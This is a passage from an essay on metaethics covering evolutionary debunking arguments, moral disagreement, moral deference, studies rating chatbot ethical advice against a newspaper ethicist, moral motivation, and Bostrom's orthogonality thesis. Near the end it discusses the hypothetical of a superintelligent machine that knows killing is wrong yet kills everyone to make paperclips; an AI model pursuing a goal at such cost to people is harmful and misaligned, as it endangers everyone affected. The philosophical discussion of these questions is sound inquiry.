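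A variation on Joyce's pill suggests that Modal Security is too strong. Suppose a pill has made Ben believe that 1,009 is prime, and nobody has ever been able to make a pill with any other effect. The number is necessarily prime, and Ben could not easily have taken a pill that misled him. Yet when he finds out about the pill, he should surely check by dividing. Clarke-Doane could answer that getting beliefs from pills is an unsafe method in general. Joyce could then say the same about getting beliefs from whatever helped our ancestors have children. Woods likewise argues that a belief's origin can oblige someone to look for further reasons, and to suspend judgment until she finds them, even if it doesn't show that the belief is unsafe.

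The argument from upbringing threatens safety more directly, as Clarke-Doane acknowledges. If Mary had grown up somewhere else, she might not have objected to pushing in. But if nobody queues there, pushing in doesn't take anyone's place, so that belief and her actual one could both be true, because they are about different circumstances. Her conviction is unsafe only if a different childhood could easily have given her a different principle about unfair advantages.

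### Enoch's third factor

Two things can go together without either causing the other. Swallows leave at about the time the leaves fall, because both respond to autumn. Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, thinks that realists can explain the match between moral beliefs and moral truths in this way. He argues roughly as follows:

1. Survival is at least somewhat good.
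2. Natural selection favours creatures that do what helps them survive and reproduce.
3. People tend to do what they think is good, so natural selection favours the belief that things which promote survival are good.
4. Since survival is good, many of these beliefs are true.

On Enoch's account, natural selection pushed people towards beliefs that promote survival, and many of those beliefs are true because survival is good. People's ancestors did not need to perceive any moral truths. The account would answer Street's dilemma because it explains why the match between moral beliefs and moral truths is not a coincidence, without claiming that natural selection tracked moral truth.

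The obvious objection is that Enoch's first step is itself a moral belief, and natural selection would have given people that belief whether or not it was true. A bee capable of philosophy could likewise start from the premise that whatever serves the hive is good, note that natural selection made bees value what serves the hive, and conclude that bees are reliable about morality. Enoch can again compare morality with eyesight, but scientists who began by trusting their eyes went on to discover blind spots and optical illusions, so their investigation could have shown that their eyes were unreliable. By contrast, almost any creature that followed Enoch's steps would conclude that its own values were right.

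Even so, Enoch has a reasonable answer to the challenge as Field posed it, because Field grants that the beliefs are true and asks how that could be more than luck. The answer does not help someone who has already stopped trusting her moral beliefs. It is also incomplete, since the goodness of survival does not explain how people came to be right about the interests of animals, or about keeping a promise to a dying person.

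Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, tries to avoid assuming that the disputed belief is true by considering both possibilities. If it is true, realists can explain how natural selection led people towards moral truths. If it is false, people are badly mistaken about morality, and realists should accept that. Skarsaune concludes that the dilemma gives realists no new reason to worry in either case. But a realist who does not know whether the belief is true still does not know whether to trust her moral beliefs.

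Other realists defend the view that natural selection did track moral truth. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to this view are flawed. The view is most plausible if moral facts are ordinary natural facts. If wrongness were the same thing as damaging cooperation, for instance, our ancestors would have had good reason to notice it. Street replies that a realist must then explain how people know that this is what wrongness is, since natural selection influenced that belief too.

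### Can reasoning correct the course?

People can question the tendencies they inherited, and Street agrees that such reflection has greatly changed their moral views. But she thinks that reflection consists in testing some moral judgments against others, so if natural selection distorted nearly all of them, people are using distorted judgments to test other distorted judgments.

This goes too far if it means that flawed beliefs can never help correct each other. Surveyors get accurate maps from slightly inaccurate instruments by measuring the same distance several times, so that the errors tend to cancel out. But the errors do not cancel out if every instrument is wrong in the same direction, as Street thinks moral judgments may be.

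People have corrected some of their natural beliefs about the physical world. For example, many expect a ball dropped by a runner to fall straight down, but it keeps moving forward as it falls. Physicists reasoned their way to a better theory with the brains they had inherited, but they could also test it by dropping a ball and watching. Moral reasoners can check whether their principles conflict and whether they have the facts right, but they have no comparable way to test their principles by observation.

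*Evolution, naturalism, and the worthwhile* gives a different reply to Joyce, arguing that even if the moral sense is a biological adaptation, developed moral traditions, such as Aristotle's ethics of living well, can give it new roles. Mathematics developed in a similar way. Natural selection may have given people a sense of small numbers, but it did not equip them to compare infinite sets, which mathematicians learned to do. However, this analogy is of little use to realists if the same evolutionary challenge also undermines mathematics.

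### Is mathematics any better off?

Joyce thinks that mathematics is safe from his argument. He says that nobody can explain why believing that 1 + 1 = 2 helped our ancestors without assuming that 1 + 1 *is* 2. Suppose that a man sees one wolf go into a cave and then another. If he concludes that the cave is empty, he may be killed, and his mistake seems to be one of arithmetic.

Clarke-Doane disagrees. We can explain the man's danger without mentioning numbers, by saying that there is a wolf in the cave and another wolf in the cave. The wolves would be just as dangerous if numbers did not exist. He adds that even if every explanation did require arithmetic, this would justify believing in arithmetic but would not explain why people are reliable about it. In *Ethics and Mathematics*, Clarke-Doane (2010) finds it plausible that the reliability challenge is as strong against mathematical realism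 as it is against moral realism, but says that this depends on claims in the philosophy of mathematics that many people doubt.

The best reason for treating moral beliefs differently from logical and mathematical ones is still Woods's point that a sceptic cannot argue against logic and mathematics without using them. A sceptic uses them when she claims that the best explanation of people's beliefs leaves out whether the beliefs are true. Street defends this claim partly by arguing that her explanation has fewer assumptions, and that comparison requires counting and logical inference. Estimating how likely each explanation is may also require probability theory.

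Woods calls an argument that defeats itself in this way self-effacing, and thinks that its failure gives us a reason to keep our logical and mathematical beliefs. A sceptic might try to use less mathematics, for example by replacing "2 + 5 = 7" with a long statement in pure logic about two things of one kind and five of another. But probability theory is harder to replace, and she would still have to rely on logic.

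Woods has shown that nobody can use this argument to reject all of logic and mathematics, but he has not explained how people came to be right about them, so Field's challenge remains. Similarly, a person may be unable to stop trusting their memory, because they would have to remember their reasons for distrusting it, but this does not make it accurate.

Woods suggests one way for moral realists to protect morality as he protects logic. If moral truths depended on norms for belief, a sceptic would have to rely on those norms while arguing against morality. But it is hard to derive a moral norm such as "wait your turn" from a norm for belief such as "believe what the evidence supports".

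### Doubting some moral beliefs and not others

A more modest argument uses the origins of moral beliefs to discredit only some of them. It has this form:

1. A certain feature of a situation changes people's moral judgment.
2. That feature is morally irrelevant.
3. So people should not trust their judgment where this feature makes the difference.

Street's example of outsiders fits this pattern. People are inclined to treat outsiders worse because doing so helped their ancestors, and few who think about it believe that being an outsider makes a person deserve less.

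Greene has made a similar argument about the footbridge. He thinks people are especially averse to pushing the large man because the aversion evolved when violence was face to face, and that whether someone uses his hands or a lever makes no moral difference. But Cushman's experiments suggest that people also object to using someone's death as a means, and many philosophers think this does matter morally. If they are right, the aversion may be partly right too, and we can't work out which part is right just by learning how it evolved.

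A biologist or psychologist can establish the first step of the argument, but the second is a moral judgment. Lieberman and her colleagues found that the longer people had lived with a sibling of the opposite sex, the more strongly they condemned incest. This discredits the extra severity, because almost nobody thinks that whether other people's actions are wrong depends on who lived in one's own childhood home. It does not affect objections to incest based on harm.

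Because the argument relies on a moral judgment, a more thorough sceptic can ask where that judgment came from. Some utilitarians reply that natural selection would have favoured concern for relatives and allies, so it is unlikely to have produced the belief that everyone's suffering matters equally. But the lack of an evolutionary explanation doesn't make a belief true, and belief in astrology probably lacks one too. The utilitarian also starts from the belief that suffering is bad, which Street would expect natural selection to have produced.

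Suppose Mary learns that she gets angrier at queue-jumpers who have foreign accents. She should discount the extra anger, because she thinks accents have nothing to do with who should go first. But her discovery does not cast doubt on her belief that the man who jumped the queue took an unfair advantage. An argument for rejecting that belief because of its origin would also apply to her belief that accents do not matter, leaving her no reason to discount the extra anger.

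## Do disagreement and expert advice set moral beliefs apart from factual ones?

A surveyor who doubts her measurements can compare them with other people's. If ten surveyors measure a field independently and get almost the same area, they are probably close to the truth. If they get ten very different areas, none of them should be confident. Many philosophers think that moral beliefs fail this kind of test:

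1. If moral questions had answers that people could reach by reasoning, well-informed people who thought carefully would tend to agree about them.
2. Such people have disagreed about many moral questions for centuries.
3. So those questions either have no answers or have answers that people cannot reach by reasoning.

Mackie used a version of this argument to support error theory. He thought that people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, rather than the other way round. Alex Rosenberg, a philosopher quoted in Leiter Reports (2015), contrasts morality with mathematics. He thinks mathematicians agree about so many truths that they may have some way of perceiving them directly, but that moral disagreement is too persistent, even among experts, to support the same claim about right and wrong.

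The argument threatens moral realism and the justification claim, but not the causal claim, since two people can reach opposite convictions through reasons that each finds compelling. Disagreement alone is also not enough to support the argument. Historians still disagree about why the western Roman Empire fell because they lack evidence, but nobody concludes that it fell for no reason. The strength of the argument therefore depends largely on why people disagree about morality.

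### Ignorance, interest and values

Jonas (2019), in *Mathematical and moral disagreement*, calls a disagreement fundamental only if both people are equally well placed to judge, mean the same thing by their words, and would still disagree in ideal conditions. Suppose two friends disagree about the death penalty. If one would change his mind on learning how often courts convict innocent people, their disagreement is not fundamental. It may be fundamental if they agree about all the facts and still disagree about whether a murderer deserves to die.

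Clear cases of moral disagreement without factual disagreement are hard to find. The philosopher Richard Brandt looked for one among the Hopi of Arizona and described what he found in *Hopi Ethics* (1954). Hopi children kept small birds on strings and played with them so roughly that the birds seldom lived long, and most adults saw little wrong with this. Brandt asked whether they thought that birds feel no pain, or that animals are rewarded after death, but found no such belief. He may have missed one, and people who have never had to defend a custom may not have thought much about it. Thomas Pölzler doubts that empirical studies have yet established deep moral disagreement that does not depend on factual disagreement, bias or irrationality, according to a review of his book *Moral Reality and the Empirical Sciences* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

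However, realists cannot assume that ignorance explains the rest. Smyth (2019), in *Moral disagreement and non-moral ignorance*, criticises the idea that many false moral beliefs come from ignorance of non-moral facts. He thinks anyone who claims we know many moral truths should explain why whole populations have failed to converge on them. Slaveholders, for example, lived beside the people they enslaved and could see them suffer. Self-interest explains their views better than ignorance does, and realists can say that it distorts moral judgment as it distorts a tobacco company's judgment about cancer.

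Self-interest does not explain why philosophers disagree about runaway trolleys. In the 2020 survey of philosophers, roughly a third of respondents favored each of the three main kinds of ethical theory, which put consequences, duties or virtues first. Yet about three-quarters thought capital punishment was impermissible. People can evidently agree on a verdict without agreeing on the principle behind it, much as mathematicians used calculus for well over a century before they agreed on its foundations. But the agreement on capital punishment is weaker evidence than it seems, because academic philosophers tend to share a political outlook.

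### The continuum hypothesis

Mathematicians have fundamental disagreements too. Cantor proved that there are more points on a line than there are whole numbers, although both are infinite. His continuum hypothesis states that there is no size in between. In 1938 Gödel showed that the standard axioms of set theory cannot disprove the hypothesis, and in 1963 Paul Cohen showed that they cannot prove it either (assuming the axioms are consistent). Some set theorists want new axioms to settle the question. Jonas describes Hugh Woodin's work on a principle that would make the hypothesis true. Others, such as Stevo Todorcevic and Justin Moore, favour a method that expands the universe of sets, and one of the strongest axioms based on this method makes the hypothesis false. They disagree even though none of them lacks information or misunderstands the terms.

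Enoch thinks that disagreement in mathematics helps moral realists. When two people disagree about arithmetic, we assume that one of them is mistaken, and we don't conclude that there are no arithmetical facts. Moral realists may treat moral disagreement the same way.

Jonas replies that realists about mathematics can be pluralists instead. The set theorist Joel David Hamkins, for example, thinks that the continuum hypothesis is true in some universes of sets and false in others, and that these universes are all equally real. On this view, neither Woodin nor Todorcevic needs to be wrong. They are exploring different parts of mathematical reality, and they differ about which part is more beautiful or useful.

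Jonas thinks moral realists cannot say the same about the two friends. If the death penalty is right in one "moral universe" and wrong in another, we need to know what a moral universe is. If it is a culture, moral truth depends on what people in that culture think, which realists deny. If it is a complete set of moral facts, realists will say that only one set is correct. People also use morality to decide what to do together, and a court must either execute the prisoner or not.

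Clarke-Doane also thinks that practical questions can't be treated this way, but he concludes that they are not questions of fact. Jonas draws the more modest conclusion that disagreement in set theory does nothing to excuse disagreement in ethics. She argues that pluralism need not be true for this purpose, only a coherent option for mathematical realists. That conclusion seems hasty. Woodin, who is not a pluralist, thinks the continuum hypothesis has a definite answer. If he is right, the experts disagree about a mathematical fact, and their disagreement does not show that there is no fact. Moral realists need only one such case to answer anyone who infers from disagreement alone that there are no moral facts.

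The contrast is sharper with arithmetic. Jonas herself says that a view on which claims about the whole numbers could be true in one place and false in another would not be realism. But mathematicians hardly ever disagree for long about whole numbers, except about unsolved problems. *Intuition and Observation* (2023) suggests that natural science is the real exception, because scientists nearly all agree about the observations their theories have to fit, whereas mathematicians dispute the intuitions their axioms have to fit. On this view, mathematics is more like philosophy.

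### What people say about moral disputes

Some realists argue that morality seems to ordinary people to be a matter of objective truth, and that we should presume it is until someone shows otherwise. Goodwin and Darley (2008), in *The psychology of meta-ethics*, tested how morality does seem to people. In their first experiment, 50 Princeton students read 26 statements about ethics, social conventions, taste and plain fact. One was that Boston is further north than Los Angeles, and another was that Frank Sinatra was a better singer than Michael Bolton. The students rated how strongly they agreed with each statement and said whether it was true, false or an opinion. The experimenter then chose five statements on which the student had a firm view, said that other people disagreed, and asked whether the other person was surely mistaken or whether it was possible that neither of them was.

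Goodwin and Darley counted a belief as fully objective if the student called it true (or false) and thought that anyone who disagreed was mistaken. By this measure, the students treated ethical statements as much more objective than conventions or tastes, and almost as objective as scientific facts. But the answers varied a good deal from one moral issue to another. *Objectivism relativism and squatters* (2008), a blog post on the research, quotes these figures from one of the experiments:

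| Moral claim | Average agreement (out of 6) | Share who called it true |
|---|---|---|
| Opening fire on a crowd is bad | 5.79 | 68% |
| Robbing a bank is bad | 5.77 | 61% |
| Cheating on a lifeguard exam is wrong | 5.72 | 58% |
| Conscious racial discrimination is wrong | 5.86 | 54% |
| Giving anonymously to charity is good | 5.42 | 36% |

Nearly all participants condemned racial discrimination, but almost half did not call it "true" that such discrimination is wrong. On many other moral issues, most participants regarded their own view as an opinion.

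"Opinion" is an awkward word for this purpose. Someone may call her belief in life elsewhere in the galaxy an opinion because she can't prove it, while knowing that it is either true or false. Pölzler and Wright (2019), in *Anti-Realist Pluralism*, list ten faults of this kind in earlier studies. For example, researchers often gave people no way to say that moral truth depends on culture, or that there is none. Pölzler and Wright first explained the difference between a moral judgment and a claim about the nature of morality, and checked that participants understood it. They then asked several kinds of question, including one in which participants chose whether morality is most like science or mathematics, religion, social convention, personal taste, superstition, or an exclamation such as "Yeah!"

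Most participants denied that there are objective truths about most or all moral issues, and about three-quarters favoured anti-realist answers. Many thought that the truth of a moral claim depends both on their own beliefs and on what most people in their culture believe. However, the participants were all in the United States, and many were students, which matters because *Moral objectivism across the lifespan* (2016) found that younger people regard morality as less objective than older people do. A long explanation of metaethics may also lead people to a view they did not have before. Still, the presumption in favour of realism now looks weak, and Moss et al. (2025) describe a literature in which views vary between people and between issues.

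These findings are a problem for Boudon, who held that people must see the reasons for their moral convictions as objectively valid. Someone who thinks that discrimination is wrong only by the standards of her own culture has a moral conviction but doesn't see her reasons for it as objectively valid. Boudon could reply that we should look at how people behave. A student may tick "neither of us is mistaken" in a laboratory and then argue furiously with a friend who defends discrimination. The findings are less of a problem for cognitivism, because a claim that is true relative to a culture is still true. In other work, Pölzler and Wright use ordinary people's views as evidence against noncognitivism.

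People also seem to accept something like the argument from disagreement. According to the philosopher James Beebe, Goodwin and Darley found in 2012 that people regard a moral claim as more objective when they think others agree with it.

### Are moral views converging?

If disagreement counts against moral knowledge, growing agreement should count in its favour. Boudon looked for such agreement in the World Values Survey, which covers religion, authority, morals and other subjects. He compared answers from English, French, German, Italian, Norwegian, American and Canadian respondents. Their answers to many normative questions were similar, and the remaining differences were patterned by age and education. Boudon concluded that each generation took a more rational view of morals and authority than the one before, a process he called "rationalization", using Weber's term. The process can stall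 or reverse for a while, and Boudon acknowledged that the September 11 attacks and the spread of evangelical churches gave the impression that it had, but he thought the long-term trend would continue.

The seven groups live in rich Western countries that have influenced one another for centuries, so we can't treat their answers as independent. Young and old people may also give different answers because people change their minds as they age. Ronald Inglehart, the political scientist who led the survey, found evidence against this, since generations kept many of their differences as they grew older. But he explained those differences by wealth, arguing that people who grow up without fear of hunger or war can care less about order and more about freedom and self-expression. Younger and better-educated people have usually been better off too, so his theory predicts that they will be more liberal,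 as Boudon's does.

In 2016 Michael Huemer used a much longer history to argue for moral realism. Over many centuries, and in most of the world, people have moved towards what he calls liberalism, which recognises people as moral equals, respects individual dignity and opposes gratuitous violence and coercion. They have given up slavery, judicial torture and the conquest of colonies, and extended the vote to women. Huemer argues that genes change too slowly to explain this, and that appealing to "culture" does not explain why so many cultures changed in the same direction. His own explanation is that liberal values are correct. He thinks bias and self-interest hide this from most people, but a few in each generation recognise a little more of it than the rest and gradually persuade them.

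Jeroen Hopster replied in 2020 that anti-realists can explain the same history by combining several ordinary causes, none of which requires moral facts. Countries have come to resemble each other in technology and economic life. They trade with strangers, and so need rules that strangers can accept. People learn from disasters and notice inconsistencies in their own values. Power and imitation also help explain how values spread. American occupation officials drafted Japan's constitution after the Second World War, and poorer countries sometimes copy the institutions of richer ones in the hope of becoming rich.

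The end of the Atlantic slave trade shows how these causes can work together. British campaigners persuaded Parliament to ban the trade in 1807, while it was still profitable. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated that suppressing it cost Britain nearly 2% of its national income a year for about sixty years. Wealth alone does not explain why a country would pay that much, and the campaigners' arguments probably explain a good part of it. But many other countries gave up the trade because the British navy seized their ships, so their agreement adds almost nothing to the evidence that the campaigners were right.

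Boudon could accept most of Hopster's explanation, because people who notice inconsistencies and learn from disasters are responding to reasons. Liberalization therefore supports the claim that reasons cause moral convictions better than it supports realism. Huemer's argument would be stronger if isolated societies, with different economies and no foreign military pressure, had reached the same values independently, but few such societies remain to study.

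### Taking someone's word for it

In most fields, people who disagree can ask an expert. If a chemist tells Mary that her tap water contains lead, she should believe him, even if she knows no chemistry. The philosopher Alison Hills gives a moral example. Eleanor has always enjoyed meat but realises that eating it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a friend whom she knows to be reliable. The friend says that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Many people feel that Eleanor's case lacks something that Mary's has.

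In a 2009 paper, Hills suggested that what Eleanor lacks is understanding. She may well *know* that eating meat is wrong, but to understand why, she would need to be able to explain it in her own words and draw the right conclusions about similar cases, such as leather shoes or oysters. Her friend's word alone cannot give her these abilities. Hills thinks they matter because a good person does the right thing for the reasons that make it right, and can justify what she does to others. Eleanor's reason for not eating the meat is what her friend said rather than what happened to the animal.

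This explanation does not make moral facts any stranger than mathematical ones. A student who takes a teacher's word that there are infinitely many primes also knows it without understanding why. An engineer doesn't need to understand a theorem's proof to use it, but we want people to see for themselves why cruelty is wrong.

Sarah McGrath thinks the puzzle is more serious for realists. She discusses "pure" moral deference, in which a person already has all the relevant non-moral information and takes only the moral verdict from someone else. If there are moral facts, some people presumably know more of them than others, and deferring to those people should be as sensible as deferring to a chemist. A noncognitivist can easily explain why pure moral deference seems strange. If moral judgments are attitudes, adopting one on somebody's word is like finding a joke funny because a critic recommended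 it.

One reply McGrath considers is that moral experts may exist but are hard to identify. Mary can check a forecaster's predictions against the weather, but she can check a moral adviser's verdicts only against her own moral beliefs. On this account, people are reluctant to defer because they cannot tell whom to trust, so their reluctance is not evidence against moral facts. But the reply creates a problem for realists, because Mary's own verdicts are equally hard to check.

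Other philosophers deny that deferring is always a fault. Karen Jones describes a man in a shared house who is bad at noticing when people who apply for a room are sexist. He should trust the women who live there. Enoch describes a man who has supported his country's wars at first and later regretted it, while a friend judged them better. If he now feels that a new war is just and his friend disagrees, it would be self-indulgent to rely on his own judgment, because he would be increasing the risk of supporting unjust killing for the sake of thinking for himself. The example also partly answers the problem of identifying experts, because the man can check his friend's record against his own calmer judgment in hindsight. Eleanor's deference seems worse than his partly because she could easily have thought about the question first.

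### A chatbot and the Ethicist

Since 2023, several research groups have asked whether an AI system could be the kind of adviser Eleanor consulted. In the best-known study, published in 2025, Danica Dillion and colleagues compared advice from GPT-4o, then OpenAI's latest model, with advice from Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who answers readers' moral questions in *The New York Times* as "The Ethicist". They used 50 dilemmas from his column and 900 American raters. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, the raters found the model's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced. The model used more moral and positive language, which may explain part of its advantage.

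Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, point out that GPT-4o may have been trained on some of those columns. They used an older model, GPT-4, and 20 dilemmas that Appiah had answered after its release, and they gave it one of his replies to imitate so that style would matter less. They recruited laypeople, business students and experts, including pastors, a rabbi and academics. Raters who did not know the source found the model's advice and Appiah's about equally useful. When asked to choose, they preferred the model's advice 57% of the time. The experts chose it 55.5% of the time, but that part of the study included only 11 of them, too few to show a real preference.

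In a further experiment with 642 people, those who saw only the dilemma wanted ChatGPT's advice over a human expert's in 27% of cases. People who read both answers favoured the AI system's in 47% of choices when the authors were named and 54% when they were not. The rise from 27% to 47% is hard to interpret because the question changed from whose advice people wanted to which advice was more useful. The rise from 47% to 54% is a clean comparison, and it shows that people rate the same advice lower when they know a machine wrote it. In four of the dilemmas, reading the answers made people less keen on the AI system's advice. These tended to be less emotional problems, such as whether one may move unattended beach gear, and Appiah had told the reader clearly what to do while GPT-4 was more abstract.

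People rate a language model's moral advice as sensible and useful, often as much so as an expert's, but their ratings do not show that the advice is right. We would not test a chemist's report on water by asking 900 strangers whether it sounded trustworthy. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus says that a rater who reads quickly may reject an answer that Appiah reached after long thought. In the same article, Christian Terwiesch, whose own study favoured GPT-4, says that a persuasive adviser can also persuade people that its advice is good.

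Results from a different comparison may reflect this. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) had 299 American adults rate moral evaluations without knowing their source. The participants rated GPT-4's evaluations higher than those of university students. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply to that study, attributes the higher ratings to style.

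Raters are still useful, because when a dilemma has no agreed answer, it is hard to see what else to compare advice with. This is as true of Appiah's advice as of a machine's. We can at least check whether an adviser is consistent. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, the 2023 study of advice about sacrificing one person to save five, treats consistency as a minimum requirement, which the ChatGPT of that time failed to meet. If a question has a right answer, an adviser who gives opposite answers to it must be wrong at least once. But passing this test proves little, since a bigot's advice can also be consistent.

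Hills's account suggests a better test: whether people who read the model's explanations can later judge new cases well and say why, without help. Advice that includes reasons can lead to understanding if the reader thinks about the reasons and does not just adopt the verdict. Readers may not do this, since people in Krügel's later experiment followed advice about equally whether or not it came with an argument. In a doctoral dissertation, Wolff found that advice from AI systems was as persuasive as advice from humans, and interprets this as people using advice as a mental shortcut.

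Disagreement among experts is a further obstacle to building a moral expert. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early program for advising doctors, for example when a patient refuses treatment. A medical ethicist trained it by scoring possible responses on respect for the patient's autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and justice, and then saying which response was right. The program searched for a rule that fitted all her verdicts and applied it to new cases. It could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed, so at best it predicted its trainer's verdicts, and a hospital that bought it would still have had to decide whether hers was the right judgment to rely on.

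## Would a machine that knew what was right do it?

Eleanor takes her friend's word that eating meat is wrong. If she then orders a steak without hesitation or regret, her friend may doubt that she believed it at all. Beliefs about facts do not work this way. Mary can believe the chemist who tells her there is lead in her tap water and still drink it, if she doesn't care about her health. This difference leads to a puzzle in the tradition of David Hume. Three claims each look plausible:

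1. Moral judgments are beliefs.
2. Anyone who sincerely makes a moral judgment has some motivation to act on it.
3. Beliefs do not motivate anyone without a separate desire.

These claims cannot all be true. If Eleanor's judgment is a belief, then by the third claim she could hold it without being motivated, because she might lack the separate desire. The second claim rules that out. Someone who builds a machine and hopes that enough moral knowledge will make it behave well assumes an answer to this puzzle.

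### Which claim to give up

Noncognitivists reject the first claim. On Ayer's view or Gibbard's, Eleanor's judgment is already an attitude towards eating meat, so we should expect it to move her. Externalists, such as Peter Railton and David Brink, reject the second. They think moral judgments move only people who also have a relevant desire, such as sympathy or a wish to be able to justify themselves to others. Most people have such desires, which would explain why moral judgments usually motivate them.

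Anti-Humeans, such as Thomas Nagel and John McDowell, reject the third claim. Some think a moral belief can move a person directly, and others think it produces a desire, which then moves her. Finlay (2012), in *Metaethics*, mentions another option, on which moral judgments are a third kind of state with features of both beliefs and desires.

Humeans reply that beliefs and desires relate to the world in opposite ways. Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man brings home margarine but his list has butter on it, the mistake is in his shopping, whereas if the detective's list has butter on it, the mistake is in the list. A belief is like the detective's list, because it should fit the world, and a desire is like the shopper's, because the world should be made to fit it. It is hard to see how one state could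 be both. Margaret Little answers that the two can have different contents, since Eleanor may *believe* that she ought to avoid meat and *desire* to avoid it. This shows that a belief and a desire can go together, but not that the belief can produce the desire on its own.

Neuroscientists have not settled the matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) describes an argument by Timothy Schroeder and colleagues that beliefs alone do not seem to control moral behaviour in the brain. But May (2012) points out in *Moral judgment and motivation* that many anti-Humeans accept that a desire comes before every normal action. They disagree with Humeans about whether the desire must also come before the moral belief.

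Michael Smith tries to keep all three claims by refining them. He holds that believing an act is right means believing that one would want oneself to do it if one were fully rational. Someone who believes this and feels no inclination to do it is irrational by her own standards. So Eleanor's judgment is a belief, not a desire, but if she is rational she will come to want to avoid meat. However, if fully rational people could want different things, an act might be right for one and wrong for another. Smith hopes they would all agree, but nobody has shown that they would.

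Smith also argues against externalists. Suppose a woman protests outside abortion clinics until a friend persuades her that abortion is permissible. We expect her to stop protesting. Smith thinks externalists can explain such changes only by appealing to a general desire to do whatever is right. A father with only this desire would look after his daughter because it was right, not because he cared about her. Smith calls this kind of motivation a fetish. Sigrún Svavarsdóttir replies that a good person can have both motives. The wish to be moral may lead someone to start helping a neighbour, and concern for the neighbour may then keep her going.

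### People who judge but do not care

An amoralist is someone who makes moral judgments and is completely unmoved by them. If such people are possible, the second claim is false. Bromwich (2013) notes that externalists give psychopaths and people with depression as everyday examples.

Those who defend the second claim usually answer that the amoralist does not really make moral judgments. R. M. Hare thought that such a person uses "wrong" in inverted commas, to mean what other people call wrong, as an unrepentant criminal might when he tells a judge he knows he did wrong. This doesn't seem to fit a woman who has worked for the poor for twenty years, decides she has done enough, and loses all motivation to go on, though she still thinks she ought to. She plainly knows what "ought" means. Some philosophers therefore say only that a moral judgment must be connected to others that do motivate,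 such as her own earlier ones. Jon Tresan suggests that it might be enough if such beliefs motivate people in her community. A machine that had never cared about anything moral could not meet the condition through its own earlier judgments, but it might meet Tresan's version if it had learned its moral words from people who do care.

Studies of psychopathy have given mixed results. In 1995 James Blair found that psychopaths in secure hospitals, unlike other patients, failed to draw Turiel's distinction between moral rules and conventions. They treated both as binding whatever an authority said. This suggests that they lacked moral understanding as well as moral concern. But inmates who hope for release have a reason to condemn everything. In 2012 Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl told prisoners in advance how many of the acts on a list were wrong regardless of the rules,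 so that condemning everything would not help. Prisoners with high overall psychopathy scores sorted the acts about as well as the others.

Adina Roskies thinks that some patients with damage to the ventromedial cortex, at the front of the brain, are real amoralists, people who make moral judgments without being moved to act on them. They reason about moral questions at a normal level but often fail to act accordingly, and they lack the usual skin response to emotionally charged pictures. Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine reply that these patients may be motivated by their judgments, or may use moral words only to report what other people call right. Brain scans cannot settle whether a judgment made without feeling counts as a moral judgment. But a machine's designer needs to know only whether it is possible to give correct moral answers and still fail to act on them, and these patients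 apparently do.

### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that a machine could be extremely intelligent and have no moral concern at all. According to his orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. His examples of final goals include counting the grains of sand on an island and making as many paperclips as possible. By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He allows a few exceptions, such as a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long.

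If Hume was right that beliefs do not motivate without desires, the thesis is easy to defend, because a machine could learn any truth and keep its goal. But Bostrom thinks the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. A machine might have desires strong enough to override the motivation its moral beliefs gave it. It might be very intelligent without acquiring the beliefs that would motivate it. Or its workings might be so alien that it had nothing like human beliefs and desires.

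Bostrom also separates intelligence from rationality in a fuller sense. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except any that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild pain on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom replies that the man could still be an excellent planner, and that this is the kind of ability that makes a machine powerful.

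### What a moral realist would have to add

*Bostrom on superintelligence* (2014) calls the main philosophical objection to the thesis the motivating belief objection. In full, it needs something like these steps:

1. There are moral truths.
2. A sufficiently intelligent machine would come to know them.
3. Whoever knows them has some motivation to act on them.
4. That motivation is stronger than any conflicting goal.
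5. So a sufficiently intelligent machine would act morally.

Moral realism supplies only the first step. A realist who is also an externalist, like Railton, can accept the first two steps and still expect a machine to learn every moral truth and be indifferent to them all, as a historian might learn the rules of an extinct religion.

Dung reports in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that 65% of specialists in metaethics favoured moral realism in the 2020 survey of philosophers. But they were split on whether moral judgments necessarily motivate, with 41% favouring the third step and 45% against it. The fourth step has far less support. On Mackie's reading, Plato thought that anyone who knew the Good would pursue it whatever else they wanted. But most people have at some time done what they knew was wrong, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contemporary philosophers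 reject Plato's view, apparently without exception.

Dung argues that even a strong version of the third step would not help. Philosophers who say that moral judgments necessarily motivate are usually making a claim about what counts as a moral judgment. Suppose a machine writes excellent ethics papers, says that killing is wrong, and then kills everyone to make paperclips. These philosophers would conclude that it had not sincerely judged that killing is wrong, which does not rule out such a machine.

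This answers people who derive the third step from the meaning of "moral judgment", but not anti-Humeans, who think that understanding why killing is wrong changes what a person wants. *The domain of orthogonality* argues, against Bostrom, that self-motivating moral truths would rule out a large share of the combinations of goals and intelligence. Bostrom can reply that a machine might lack whatever faculty people need to understand such truths fully. But then his thesis applies only to machines that are worse than people at something, and he elsewhere defines superintelligence as greatly exceeding human performance in virtually every domain of interest.

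### Could a machine think better of its goal?

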